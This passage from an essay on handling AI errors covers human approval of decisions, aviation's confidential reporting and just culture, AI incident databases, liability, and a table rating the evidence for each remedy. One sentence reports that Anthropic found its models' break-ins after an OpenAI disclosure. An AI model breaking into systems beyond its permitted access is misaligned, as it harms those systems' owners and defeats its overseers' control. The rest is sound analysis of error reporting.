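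The argument from accountability is sound, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A commander can answer for a system that she authorised and could stop. Approval of each decision is worth requiring when the reviewer has information the system lacks, enough time to use it and real authority to refuse. Without these, the reviewer adds little safety and may become a moral crumple zone. Requiring evidence beforehand, as Green demands, is the best way to find out whether a proposed rule would create useful reviewers or moral crumple zones.

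### Reporting errors without fear

All these remedies depend on knowing what goes wrong, and the people who know are often those who made the error. Aviation protects these people when they report it. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what happened, what they believed at the time and how they recovered, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

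Most of these reports concern errors that harmed nobody, which makes them especially useful. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can explain why it looked like the right one. The reporting system can't measure how often errors happen, because reporting is voluntary.

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, so they mostly contain harms that outsiders noticed. The database that Williams and Yampolskiy used did not list the causes of its incidents. News stories also rarely include the version of the model, its settings, how many times it had worked correctly or what the user believed about it. Without knowing what the user believed, nobody can tell an error about AI from an error with AI. MITRE's *AI Fails* invites developers to send in their own examples, but employers may still punish those who do.

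Sharing can work quickly. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 is what prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find its models' break-ins.

Aviation's schemes follow a principle called just culture. Organisations that apply it do not punish honest errors by people who acted in line with their training and experience, but do punish gross negligence and deliberate harm. A common test is whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. By that test, a forced error deserves no punishment. Santoro proposes a similar scale for military AI, under which an engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault.

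A just culture conflicts with the wish to assign blame. Victims may feel that keeping error reports confidential protects the person who hurt them, and courts may want the reports as evidence. The disclosure orders in the EU's new liability rules help victims but could also discourage engineers from writing down what went wrong. Somebody must also decide which errors were honest, and the decision may be unfair if it is made by the manager who set an impossible deadline.

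Compensation eases part of the conflict, because under product liability law a country can protect the engineer who reports a fault and still make her employer pay for the harm. Protecting people is much harder after a death, when a prosecutor may want to charge a safety driver and an investigator needs her to speak freely.

The table rates the evidence for each remedy.

| Kind of error | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
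| --- | --- | --- |
| In AI | Outside testing | Good evidence that it finds serious errors, little on how many it misses |
| In AI | Staged release | Reliably limits damage, but has missed faults that users didn't notice or report |
| In AI, and partly the others | Hazard analysis | Finds many hazards, with little evidence on harm prevented |
| About AI | Showing uncertainty | Moderate: better judgment of answers, but hidden predictions led to missed treatments |
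| About AI | Showing base rates | Moderate for medical tests, little for AI |
| About AI | Training and warnings | Mixed for training, weak for warnings |
| With AI | Narrow permissions and reversible actions | Strong reasoning and several incidents, few measurements |
| With AI | Deciding before seeing the advice | Mixed: helped when the AI was wrong in 2021, with little or no benefit in later tests |
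| With AI | Human approval of each decision | Good where the person is better at the task or knows more, poor under time pressure |
| All three | Protected incident reporting | Long experience in aviation, little in AI |
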